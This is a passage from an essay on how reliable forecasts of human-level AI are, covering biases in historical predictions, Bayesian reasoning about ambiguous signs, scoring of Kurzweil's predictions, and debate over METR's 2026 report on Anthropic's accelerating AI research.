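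Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only twelve of the dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Armstrong's original post, *AI timeline predictions*, includes a smaller analysis that leaves out repeated predictions by the same person. Its 37 dates range from 41 years before the predictor's expected death to 184 years after it. Nine fall in the last ten years of the predictor's expected life, where most would fall if the Maes-Garreau law held, and five fall in the ten years after.

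Kelly's wording, taken literally, requires only that most dates fall before the predictor's death, which is much easier to satisfy. Sotala checked this too, assuming a lifespan of 80, and found that 31 of 65 predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime. When he counted only each person's earliest prediction, 19 of 46 did. A reader asked whether pairing ages and predictions at random would give a similar share, which is the right comparison. Sotala replied, based on a scatter plot, that it roughly would.

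In *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts describes removing duplicates, survey results and most repeated predictions by the same person from the collection, and adding a few predictions it knew of, which left 65. It then calculated the correlation between each predictor's age and the predicted wait. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect linear decrease in the wait with age, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The result was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03 per cent of the variation in the waits. A few dates centuries away can hide a pattern in a sample this small, but a strong Maes-Garreau effect should still have been visible.

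These tests all concern human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone's life. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that if the law arises from a wish to avoid death, it should apply more strongly to mind copying and the singularity, the events Maes and Kelly looked at. The law may therefore hold for those predictions but not for predictions about human-level AI.

### About twenty years ahead

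The fixed-distance hypothesis fit the data better. Armstrong and Sotala reported that the most common answer put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. But only 34 of the 95 predictions in their data fell 16 to 25 years ahead, and they called the clustering weak evidence of a preference.

Some of any apparent pattern may come from how the predictions were coded. AI Impacts points out that someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" and someone who expects it "within about 100 years" may mean much the same thing, but taking midpoints could put their predictions fifty years apart. It instead recorded the years by which each statement implied that AI was more likely or less likely than not to exist. This moved the median prediction from 2030 to 2037 or 2033, depending on which of those years is used.

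Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole collection with the fifteen predictions that had already failed. The time between making a prediction and its predicted date looked similar in both groups, and they concluded that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this does not follow. A prediction can fail only once its date has passed, so short-range predictions are overrepresented among the failures.

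Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, three batches of ten-year predictions, two of twenty-year predictions and one of thirty-year predictions have failed. Ten-year predictions make up a third of all the predictions but half of the failures. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines on average than the rest, even if people never change how far ahead they predict. If the timelines are about the same, people's habits have probably changed.

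AI Impacts directly compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found similar waits until the predicted date, as the fixed-distance hypothesis requires. But most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of each other, and AI Impacts considered the evidence for the hypothesis weak.

### The missing column

The most damaging claim in Armstrong and Sotala's paper was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that this finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. The public data had no column showing who was an expert, but it did have one labelled "expert authority", which recorded one of eight ways a person might have arrived at a prediction. That label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper.

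So an expert who gave a reason for a date could count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good, Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error. Armstrong then supplied a new breakdown, which Grace published with her correction:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
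|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who worked specifically on human-level AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to place it 10 to 25 years away, and people outside all these fields rarely did. The groups are small, but these differences may mean that only some kinds of predictors favor dates about twenty years away.

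Other writers have been slow to notice the correction, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeated the claim about experts and non-experts nine years later. Part of the original paper's case still holds without that claim. Dates in the collection often differ by fifty years, so most of them must be badly wrong, whoever made them. Armstrong and Sotala also gave a general reason to expect poor predictions. Experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and most people who predict human-level AI never get that feedback.

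### Famous optimists and an early survey

The best-known early predictions came from three men: Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel Prize in Economics, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many of them to their original sources:

| Year | Predictor | Event | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer becomes world chess champion | Within 10 years |
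| 1959 | Good | A really useful artificial brain | In about 13 to 30 years |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | Within 20 years |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" |
| 1962 | Good | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI is substantially solved | Within a generation |
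| 1970 | Good | A machine far beyond any human intellect | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

Simon's chess prediction, which took forty years to come true, comes from a lecture he wrote with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) remarks on how much these very well-informed men expected to happen in about ten years.

Some of the predictions are less extreme in context. In 1960 Simon also expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, where machines would have the smallest advantage. Good's 1959 estimate applied only if somebody built the brain within a century, which he thought more likely than not. The most extreme prediction of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to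 eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and a researcher who had helped Darrach said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Armstrong and Sotala's data nonetheless list Darrach under "expert authority".

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent said in more than 50. Nearly three-quarters expected a longer wait than Simon had predicted in 1960. The 42 per cent were right that human-level AI would not arrive by 2022.

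Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer, fifty years, was a longer wait than in almost any survey since. The poll apparently offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so people who would have said thirty-five may have chosen fifty. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that little else is known about how the poll worked, including whether Michie ran it himself. But it covered far more people than all the surviving public predictions from before 1980 put together. In Armstrong and Sotala's data it counted as a single prediction, with the same weight as one remark to a journalist. (By accident, it seems to have gone in twice.)

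AI Impacts' cleaned collection contains six public predictions from before 1980, and all six give a shorter wait than the overall median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so about once in 64 times. These predictors were therefore probably more optimistic than later ones, and clearly more optimistic than Michie's respondents.

Timing may explain part of the difference. By 1972 researchers had seen fifteen years of slow progress, and Muehlhauser found that by the early to mid-1970s most of them had begun to realise how hard human-level AI would be. But Good published his prediction of about 1994 only two years before the poll, so timing is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

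### Who joins and who publishes

Two selection effects could make published dates early even if every predictor were honest and free of wishful thinking.

People who expect a technology soon are more likely to work on it. Somebody who thinks human-level AI is three centuries away will probably choose another career, so the field fills with optimists before anyone has learned much about it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades before the median researcher elsewhere in AI. Selection could explain this gap, but AGI researchers may also have known more about the problem. AI Impacts regards two decades as roughly the largest gap that selection could cause between the two groups.

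Predictions of an early arrival are also more likely to be published. A scientist who expects human-level AI in ten years has something surprising and urgent to write about, while one who expects it in 200 years has little reason to mention it. If the 27 per cent in Michie's survey who expected AI within 20 years were five times as likely as the other respondents to publish a date, they would supply about 65 per cent of the published dates. A historian reading only those dates would wrongly conclude that most of the field expected AI within 20 years.

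The way people collect predictions can add to the effect. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor. The original collection included Kurzweil's prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, but left out Kapor's prediction that none would by then. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and estimated that publication effects of all kinds move the median date earlier by less than a decade.

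The set of predictions may also reflect whom the collectors knew. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and interviews that one blogger conducted in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had paid for the search, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the group of futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with other contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different predictions.

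Surveys avoid some of these problems, but sceptics can refuse to take part. One keynote speaker declined to answer a survey by the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom, calling the questionnaire biased and talk of imminent superintelligence misguided. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents for an answer, to see whether such people expected longer waits. Three replied, and none gave a date later than the average for their group. This is mildly reassuring, but the views of the other 25 remain unknown.

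### The planning fallacy

People often underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work has usually run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. The fallacy could lead predictors to give dates that are too early even if they don't hope to escape death or want the technology at all.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in Canada when they would hand in their final-year theses. The students expected to need 33.9 more days on average, and took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given. They also estimated how long they would need if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those estimates averaged 48.6 days, and more than half the students exceeded their own worst-case estimates. These averages leave out four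 students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

In a later experiment, other students thought aloud while they made their predictions. They mostly described how they would carry out the task and paid little attention to how long earlier tasks had taken. When the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the new prediction, the bias disappeared. People predicting someone else's completion time relied more on that person's record and tended to expect the work to take longer than it did.

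An AI researcher could make the same mistake by allowing time for each step she can foresee on the way to human-level AI and leaving out the problems she can't. But the students' error is too small to explain the early predictions. Their theses took about 1.6 times as long as they expected, which would turn Simon's 20 years into 33 and move his deadline to 1993. Students who predicted a longer wait generally did take longer, but they knew what a thesis involved, and nobody had ever built a human-level AI.

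Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind" from "insight". Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, such as developing a video game, because most of the work is familiar. They have no comparable way to predict when the insight behind a breakthrough will come. Yudkowsky rejected Moore's law as a guide to when AI would arrive for the same reason.

### Telling the explanations apart

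The planning fallacy and the two selection effects are hard to separate with these data, because all three would lead the people closest to the work to give the earliest public dates. AGI researchers did give earlier dates than other AI researchers. In AI Impacts' data, futurists were slightly more optimistic than the AGI researchers, although most of them were not building anything and so had no plans of their own to be too hopeful about. Selection explains this more easily than the planning fallacy does, since people who expect large changes are more likely to become futurists. But this is weak evidence, because the sample contained only six futurists from 2000 onwards.

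Predictors' ages are unrelated to how long they expect to wait for human-level AI, which is good evidence that fear of death does not set most of their dates. AI Impacts also counts this as evidence against wishful thinking in general, but the evidence for this broader claim is much weaker. If a thirty-year-old and a seventy-year-old both want intelligent machines soon, and each predicts them fifteen years earlier as a result, age and wait will still be unrelated. The group suggests a better test, checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. If people who dread it give equally early dates, hope is probably not the main cause of early predictions.

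Another test would follow the same people as they age. In 1959, when he was 42, Good put the decisive machine about twenty years away. He put it sixteen years away in 1962 and about twenty-four years away in 1970. The wait he predicted did not shrink as he aged, which counts against the Maes-Garreau law in his case, though he may have learned that the work was harder than he had thought. Kurzweil has kept the same date for the Turing test, so his predicted wait has fallen from thirty years to three. That fits neither a constant wait nor a date set at the end of his life.

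## Ambiguous signs and how they are read

A forecaster who keeps one date for decades, as Kurzweil has, must repeatedly decide whether new results support it. Such results include a program beating a chess champion, physicists moving single atoms, and treated mice outliving untreated ones. A result is evidence that a technology is near only if it would have been less likely with the technology far off. Progress alone does not show this, because almost every field makes progress, including fields whose main goal is a century away.

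### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an event is its probability if the technology is near, divided by its probability if the technology is far off.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 30 per cent chance that human-level AI is near, meaning within ten years. A company then announces that its new model has broken several records. Companies often break records, so she gives the announcement a probability of 0.9 if human-level AI is near and 0.8 if it is far off. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, her belief that human-level AI is near should become

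(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33

The announcement is an ambiguous sign, meaning that people take it to show that the technology is near, though it would be almost as likely if the technology were far off. It should raise her belief only from 30 per cent to about 33. If no record had been broken, the same formula (with 0.1 and 0.2 in place of 0.9 and 0.8) would have lowered her belief to about 18 per cent. That change would have been larger because she expected a record whether the technology was near or far off.

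Weak signs can add up. A 30 per cent chance equals odds of 0.43 to 1, and each independent sign multiplies the odds by 1.125. Ten of them raise the odds to about 1.39 to 1, a probability of about 58 per cent. An advocate who points to many small advances may therefore have a good case, if the signs are independent and he also counts the advances that did not happen.

Each missing sign halves the odds that human-level AI is near, which cancels the effect of almost six signs that appeared. If a forecaster starts at 30 per cent, looks for twelve signs and finds ten, her belief should fall to about 26 per cent. A reader who starts at the same point but hears only about the ten successes will wrongly raise his belief to 58 per cent. Suppose an author can choose from a hundred possible signs. About 90 of them will appear if human-level AI is near and about 80 if it is far off, so he can fill a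 list of ten in either case. Readers who know how he made the list should stay at 30 per cent.

Signs are independent if, once we know whether the technology is near, seeing one makes the others no more likely. If one new model sets records on ten similar tests, those records are not independent, because they have a common cause. If the first record makes the other nine almost certain, all ten count as one sign, and belief should rise to 33 per cent. The same is true of the opinions of ten experts who have all looked at the same chart.

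### The successful first step

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said machines might translate usefully in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

The Israeli philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation at MIT before he became the field's best-known critic. He thought that when a machine did something for the first time, even badly, people tended to assume the hard part was over. In his view, getting from nothing to a poor translation was much easier than getting from a poor translation to a good one. He illustrated the difficulty with the sentence "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that the pen must be a child's playpen because a box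 does not fit inside a writing pen, but no dictionary or rule of grammar contains that fact. In 1966 a committee advising the American government saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future, and most of the funding disappeared.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended Bar-Hillel's point to all of AI. He compared the field's early claims to those of a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. His criticism became so well known that *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used it as one of five test cases, along with Kurzweil's predictions.

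The first-step fallacy is to treat an early success as a known share of the work. If the first step takes two years and the job has ten equal steps, the whole job will take twenty years, but the first success doesn't show how many steps remain or whether they are equal. A quick early success is almost as likely when only the beginning of a problem is easy as when the whole problem is, so it is weak evidence that the whole problem is easy.

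Some first steps do lead to the goal, though. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 covered about 37 metres. Less than two years later they flew 39 kilometres in an improved machine of the same basic design. Anyone who had dismissed the 1903 flight as a dead end would have been wrong. To judge whether a first step leads to the goal, a forecaster has to know what obstacles remain and whether the same method can overcome them. Bar-Hillel could name an obstacle for machine translation, which needed knowledge of the everyday world that more rules of grammar would not supply.

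Bar-Hillel was also wrong to conclude that fully automatic translation of high quality was unattainable. Neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text can now translate his sentence about the pen correctly. They arrived about sixty years after the Georgetown demonstration and use little of its method, so the demonstration was a very poor guide to when the goal would be reached.

Forecasters who extrapolate METR's time horizon can partly answer Bar-Hillel's objection, because they rely on many observed doublings on one scale rather than a single success. However, that scale covers mostly software tasks.

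### Goals that nothing can miss

A forecaster who never says what would count as arrival or failure can treat any event as support for her prediction. She can read a fast year as a sign that the technology is coming quickly, and a slow year as a sign that researchers are laying foundations. If she would have counted either result as support, then neither was less likely on the view she rejects than on her own, and the likelihood ratio is one.

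The meaning of "nanotechnology" stretched in this way until it covered sun cream. Terms such as AGI and superintelligence have a similar problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that people who compare AI timelines are often talking about different things. One person means the year a system with certain abilities exists, another the year it changes the physical world, and a third the point after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome.

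Suppose someone predicts AGI by the end of 2027, and by then AI writes nearly all software but cannot be trusted to run a small business. The predictor and a critic can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, so neither learns anything about their earlier reasoning.

Detailed rules, like the ones Kurzweil and Kapor wrote for their bet, prevent this. But a precise test may measure the wrong thing. Simon's prediction about chess was clear, and the machine that finally fulfilled it could only play chess.

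### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, a combined 86 per cent. Admirers often repeat the figure, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* recounts that Diamandis and Kurzweil founded Singularity University to teach executives about accelerating technologies.

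Stuart Armstrong, who had analysed the AI predictions with Sotala, asked volunteers to judge the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions split about evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought pretty good for predictions ten years ahead. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on a five-point scale from true to false. About half of the judgements were "false", another 15 per cent were "weakly false", and about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true".

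The 86 per cent figure is for 2009, so it does not directly contradict the results for 2019. It is fairer to compare it with the figure of roughly half, which is also for 2009.

Several things could explain that gap without any dishonesty. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a reader pointed out that whether judges accept a vague prediction depends on how charitable they are. The same reader noticed a bias against Kurzweil, because if he expressed himself badly and the judges misunderstood him, they were in effect scoring random statements about the future, most of which are false.

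Kurzweil's score also depends on how a judge divides the text. Suppose each prediction has three independent parts, and each part has an 80 per cent chance of being right. A judge who scores the parts separately will give him about 80 per cent, while one who requires all three to be right will give him about 51 per cent.

The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements for 2019, and they judged all five false. Several concerned virtual reality, such as the claim that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through special lenses. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong reasonably defended it as a real prediction, because in 1999 many people expected utopian changes. But an underclass would probably have persisted whether or not technology was accelerating as Kurzweil believed, and a percentage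 score gives this statement as much weight as a bold claim about computer circuits.

Kurzweil had also predicted that most meetings and teaching would take place remotely. This was false in 2019 and became true for a while in 2020. A generous scorer could call the prediction correct but a year late, but it would still be poor evidence for the law of accelerating returns, since the technology for remote meetings had existed for years before the pandemic forced people to use it.

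Some readers think Kurzweil is usually right about what will happen but wrong about when. They say many of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. His 1999 prediction of human-level AI by 2029 should then come true around 2039 if he is always ten years early, or around 2059 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. Armstrong doubted that the errors follow any such rule. Recent progress in AI is also a good reason to think the AI prediction will do better than his predictions about virtual reality.

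### When critics move the standard

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes rather talk about poetry than play. In 1996, when Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

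Hofstadter had good grounds for changing his mind. Deep Blue won largely by examining enormous numbers of positions, which few would call general intelligence, and he admitted that he had been wrong about chess. But a critic who decides after every success that the task didn't require general intelligence can never be proved wrong. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet, and AI researchers have complained about this habit for decades.

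Suppose a critic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI is near. She names three achievements in advance and says each is three times as likely if it is near as if it is not. If all three happen, and they are independent, her odds should rise 27-fold, from 1:9 to 3:1, which takes her belief from 10 per cent to 75 per cent. If she instead decides after each one that it was never a real test, she will wrongly stay at 10 per cent.

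She may sometimes be right to change a ratio afterwards. If she learns that a program succeeded by a trick that works nowhere else, she can reasonably conclude that the success was likely even if human-level AI is far off. But after this has happened three times, she has learned that she is bad at judging which tasks are hard for machines. The tasks that still look hard to her may be easier than she thinks, which is a reason to raise her estimate.

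Critics may also have less to retract than their opponents claim. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him. Many AI researchers treated his loss as a refutation. Dreyfus correctly answered that he had only described the programs of the time, but many readers had taken the remark as a sign of what computers would never do.

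People can count failures as selectively as successes. A critic can always find a silly mistake by the latest chatbot, but such mistakes are evidence that human-level AI is far off only if they would be much rarer when it is near. That is doubtful, because the abilities of AI systems have developed so unevenly. A system may well do brilliant work in one field and fail at something simple in another until very shortly before it matches people in every field.

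### Mathematics in 2026

The best way to keep people from changing their standards later is to specify in advance what would count as a sign that a technology is near. Mathematics is well suited to this because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet on five tasks that Marcus did not expect AI to master by 2029. One was to convert arbitrary proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check.

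In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in eleven days under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which its agents had produced in 24 days. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Marcus had specified "arbitrary" proofs, and two successes don't show that AI can handle every proof, but it would be hard to name two more demanding ones. Marcus, a prominent sceptic, set this standard himself, and AI has either met it three years early or come very close.

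The Riemann hypothesis is an even clearer case. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and if true, it would reveal a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and surveys of AI researchers later used such problems as a milestone. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. Nobody could have adjusted the goal to fit the result or needed to search through hundreds of minor problems for a success worth reporting.

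How far the proof should move a forecaster depends on why she thought human-level AI was far off. The probabilities here are invented:

| View | Belief before | Chance of the proof by 2026 on this view | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is near | 30% | 40% | 63% |
| It is far off, because present methods cannot do original work | 50% | 2% | 5% |
| It is far off, because present methods work well only where answers can be checked | 20% | 30% | 32% |

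The proof doubles her confidence that human-level AI is near. It also nearly eliminates the sceptical view that machines cannot have original ideas, and strengthens the view that they will master mathematics first but struggle with work that nobody can grade. Critics who always held the second view have no need to change it, but those who held the first and now say that mathematics was never a good test are changing their standard.

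Advocates can misread the same result by taking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to mean that AI has covered most of the distance to human-level ability in everything else. This is Bar-Hillel's fallacy, though with a much more impressive first step. A computer can check a proof, but it can check few of the answers involved in running a hospital or judging which research project deserves ten years of funding.

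### METR's report on Anthropic

People can disagree widely about what even a careful measurement shows. Within weeks, METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, had led several forecasters to predict earlier dates, while others thought people had concluded too much from it.

METR's public estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving comes from a single index, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard AI tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's best models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

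The index covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. METR also offers two explanations for the lower estimate it gets when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

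The shape of the curve is also disputed. In 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more powerful family of models. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models METR included rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. The difference matters for forecasting because a jump raises the level only once, while a faster rate adds more every year.

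Readers cannot settle such questions from the public version, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. The company withheld this information because it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw all of it remained uncertain.

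An outsider therefore has to ask how likely METR would have been to reach this conclusion if the acceleration were small. METR took no payment, though it depends on AI companies for access. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking less likely. METR also did not simply accept the company's account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The redactions are a good reason to trust the figure less, but not to ignore it.

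The boldest interpretation came a day later, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues that a doubled pace implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. AI improves because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better methods. If each used to supply half of the growth, and growth in training compute has not sped up, then better methods must supply three times as much as before. Finding them takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally, tripling progress on methods through labour alone requires nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises her guess to about ten because researchers use up the easier ideas faster. If the speed-up keeps compounding, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence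 within a year.

Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure. Such self-reports should be treated with caution. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

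The economist Karthik Tadepalli had at first largely accepted METR's findings, using a labour speed-up of seven. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, explains why he changed his mind. He uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Seven times as much labour multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Losing 91 per cent of the computing power for experiments would divide progress by the same amount. So if the speed-up were sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 91 per cent of that computing power to giving up its best AI models. By similar reasoning, it should prefer dismissing 98 per cent of its researchers to giving up those models. Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree.

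OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question about what they would give up to keep using the newest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This compares the newest models with an older one rather than with no AI, and it comes from a different company, so the figure for Anthropic is probably higher. Tadepalli also expects it to be higher, but not nearly as high as seven.

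Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers another explanation for much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's guess of about 80 per cent. His argument is plausible, but he infers the extra computing power from what a sensible company would do, and Anthropic may have been unable to get enough chips.

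In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that readers had treated as one. He thinks the report strongly supports the first, that AI will soon automate AI research. He finds only moderate support for the second, that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, even with a fixed stock of computers. He says the second question could still go either way.

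He breaks Good's feedback loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because AI seems to have added a great deal of labour after only a modest rise in its scores. The second link looks only slightly stronger. The report is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in computing power, but experiments could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. The third link also looks a bit stronger.

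Davidson also answers sceptics who doubt that AI caused the acceleration. He argues that if AI did not supply much extra labour, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected, so the third link is stronger than the sceptics thought. He grants that this may not follow if growth in hiring or experimental compute also sped up. Tadepalli thinks it did, so much of their disagreement depends on how fast Anthropic's experimental compute grew.

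Tadepalli's main objection would stand even if AI had caused the whole acceleration. METR studied progress towards automating AI research, but superintelligence, as he uses the word, requires AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Many people who predict later dates expect a long delay between automated AI research and superintelligence, because AI companies would have to collect data in fields where they have little and where success is hard to grade. The report contains no evidence about that delay, so it gives them no reason to change their minds about it.

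He is right about the delay, but the report can still be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028, and a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year, which makes a 15 per cent chance of both. If the report raises the first figure to 60 per cent and doesn't change the second, the combined chance doubles to 30 per cent. For a reader who puts the second figure at 4 per cent, the combined chance also doubles, but only from 1.2 to 2.4 per cent, which gives little reason to change any plans.

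Tadepalli also points to contrary evidence that received less attention. He had expected better internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Google DeepMind, but Google's newest models have largely closed the gap in public tests. If help from AI were now decisive, the companies with the best AI should have increased their lead. He admits that OpenAI and Anthropic may still be ahead with unreleased models.

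How much the report should change anyone's mind also depends on what they expected. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so a figure near 2 gave him good reason to revise his views. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his because he had believed Anthropic's estimate, six weeks earlier, of a speed-up of at least 1.5.

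## Why near dates attract money, recruits and attention

Forecasters can argue for months about a report like METR's, but investors, job applicants and governments often have to act sooner. If they believe a technology is near, they may fund it, work on it or try to stop it, and their actions can hasten or delay its arrival.

Since the 1990s a group of mostly European researchers has studied the effects of predictions. They call their field the sociology of expectations, and they treat a promise about technology as an action that has consequences whether or not the promise comes true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as looking at the future instead of into it. According to a founding article of the field, quoted by Nerlich (2017), expectations attract allies such as investors and regulators and help in "building mutually binding obligations and agendas".

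### From a promise to an obligation

A new technology costs money before it works, so somebody has to believe in it before there is much evidence. Joly argues in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that a promise attracts support if it offers to solve an urgent problem and comes from someone credible. Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that promises then turn into requirements. Once funders accept that something can be done, they expect somebody to do it.

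In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years, and that it would help people with mental disorders. In January 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as one of two "flagships", each due to receive about a billion euros. Audétat (2022) says in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* that both winners had campaigned with promises.

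The money bound Markram's team to contracts, deadlines and partners at dozens of institutions, and many people's jobs now depended on the project. About two months later, the United States announced a large rival brain initiative, so any European politician who wanted to withdraw could expect to be told that the Americans would win.

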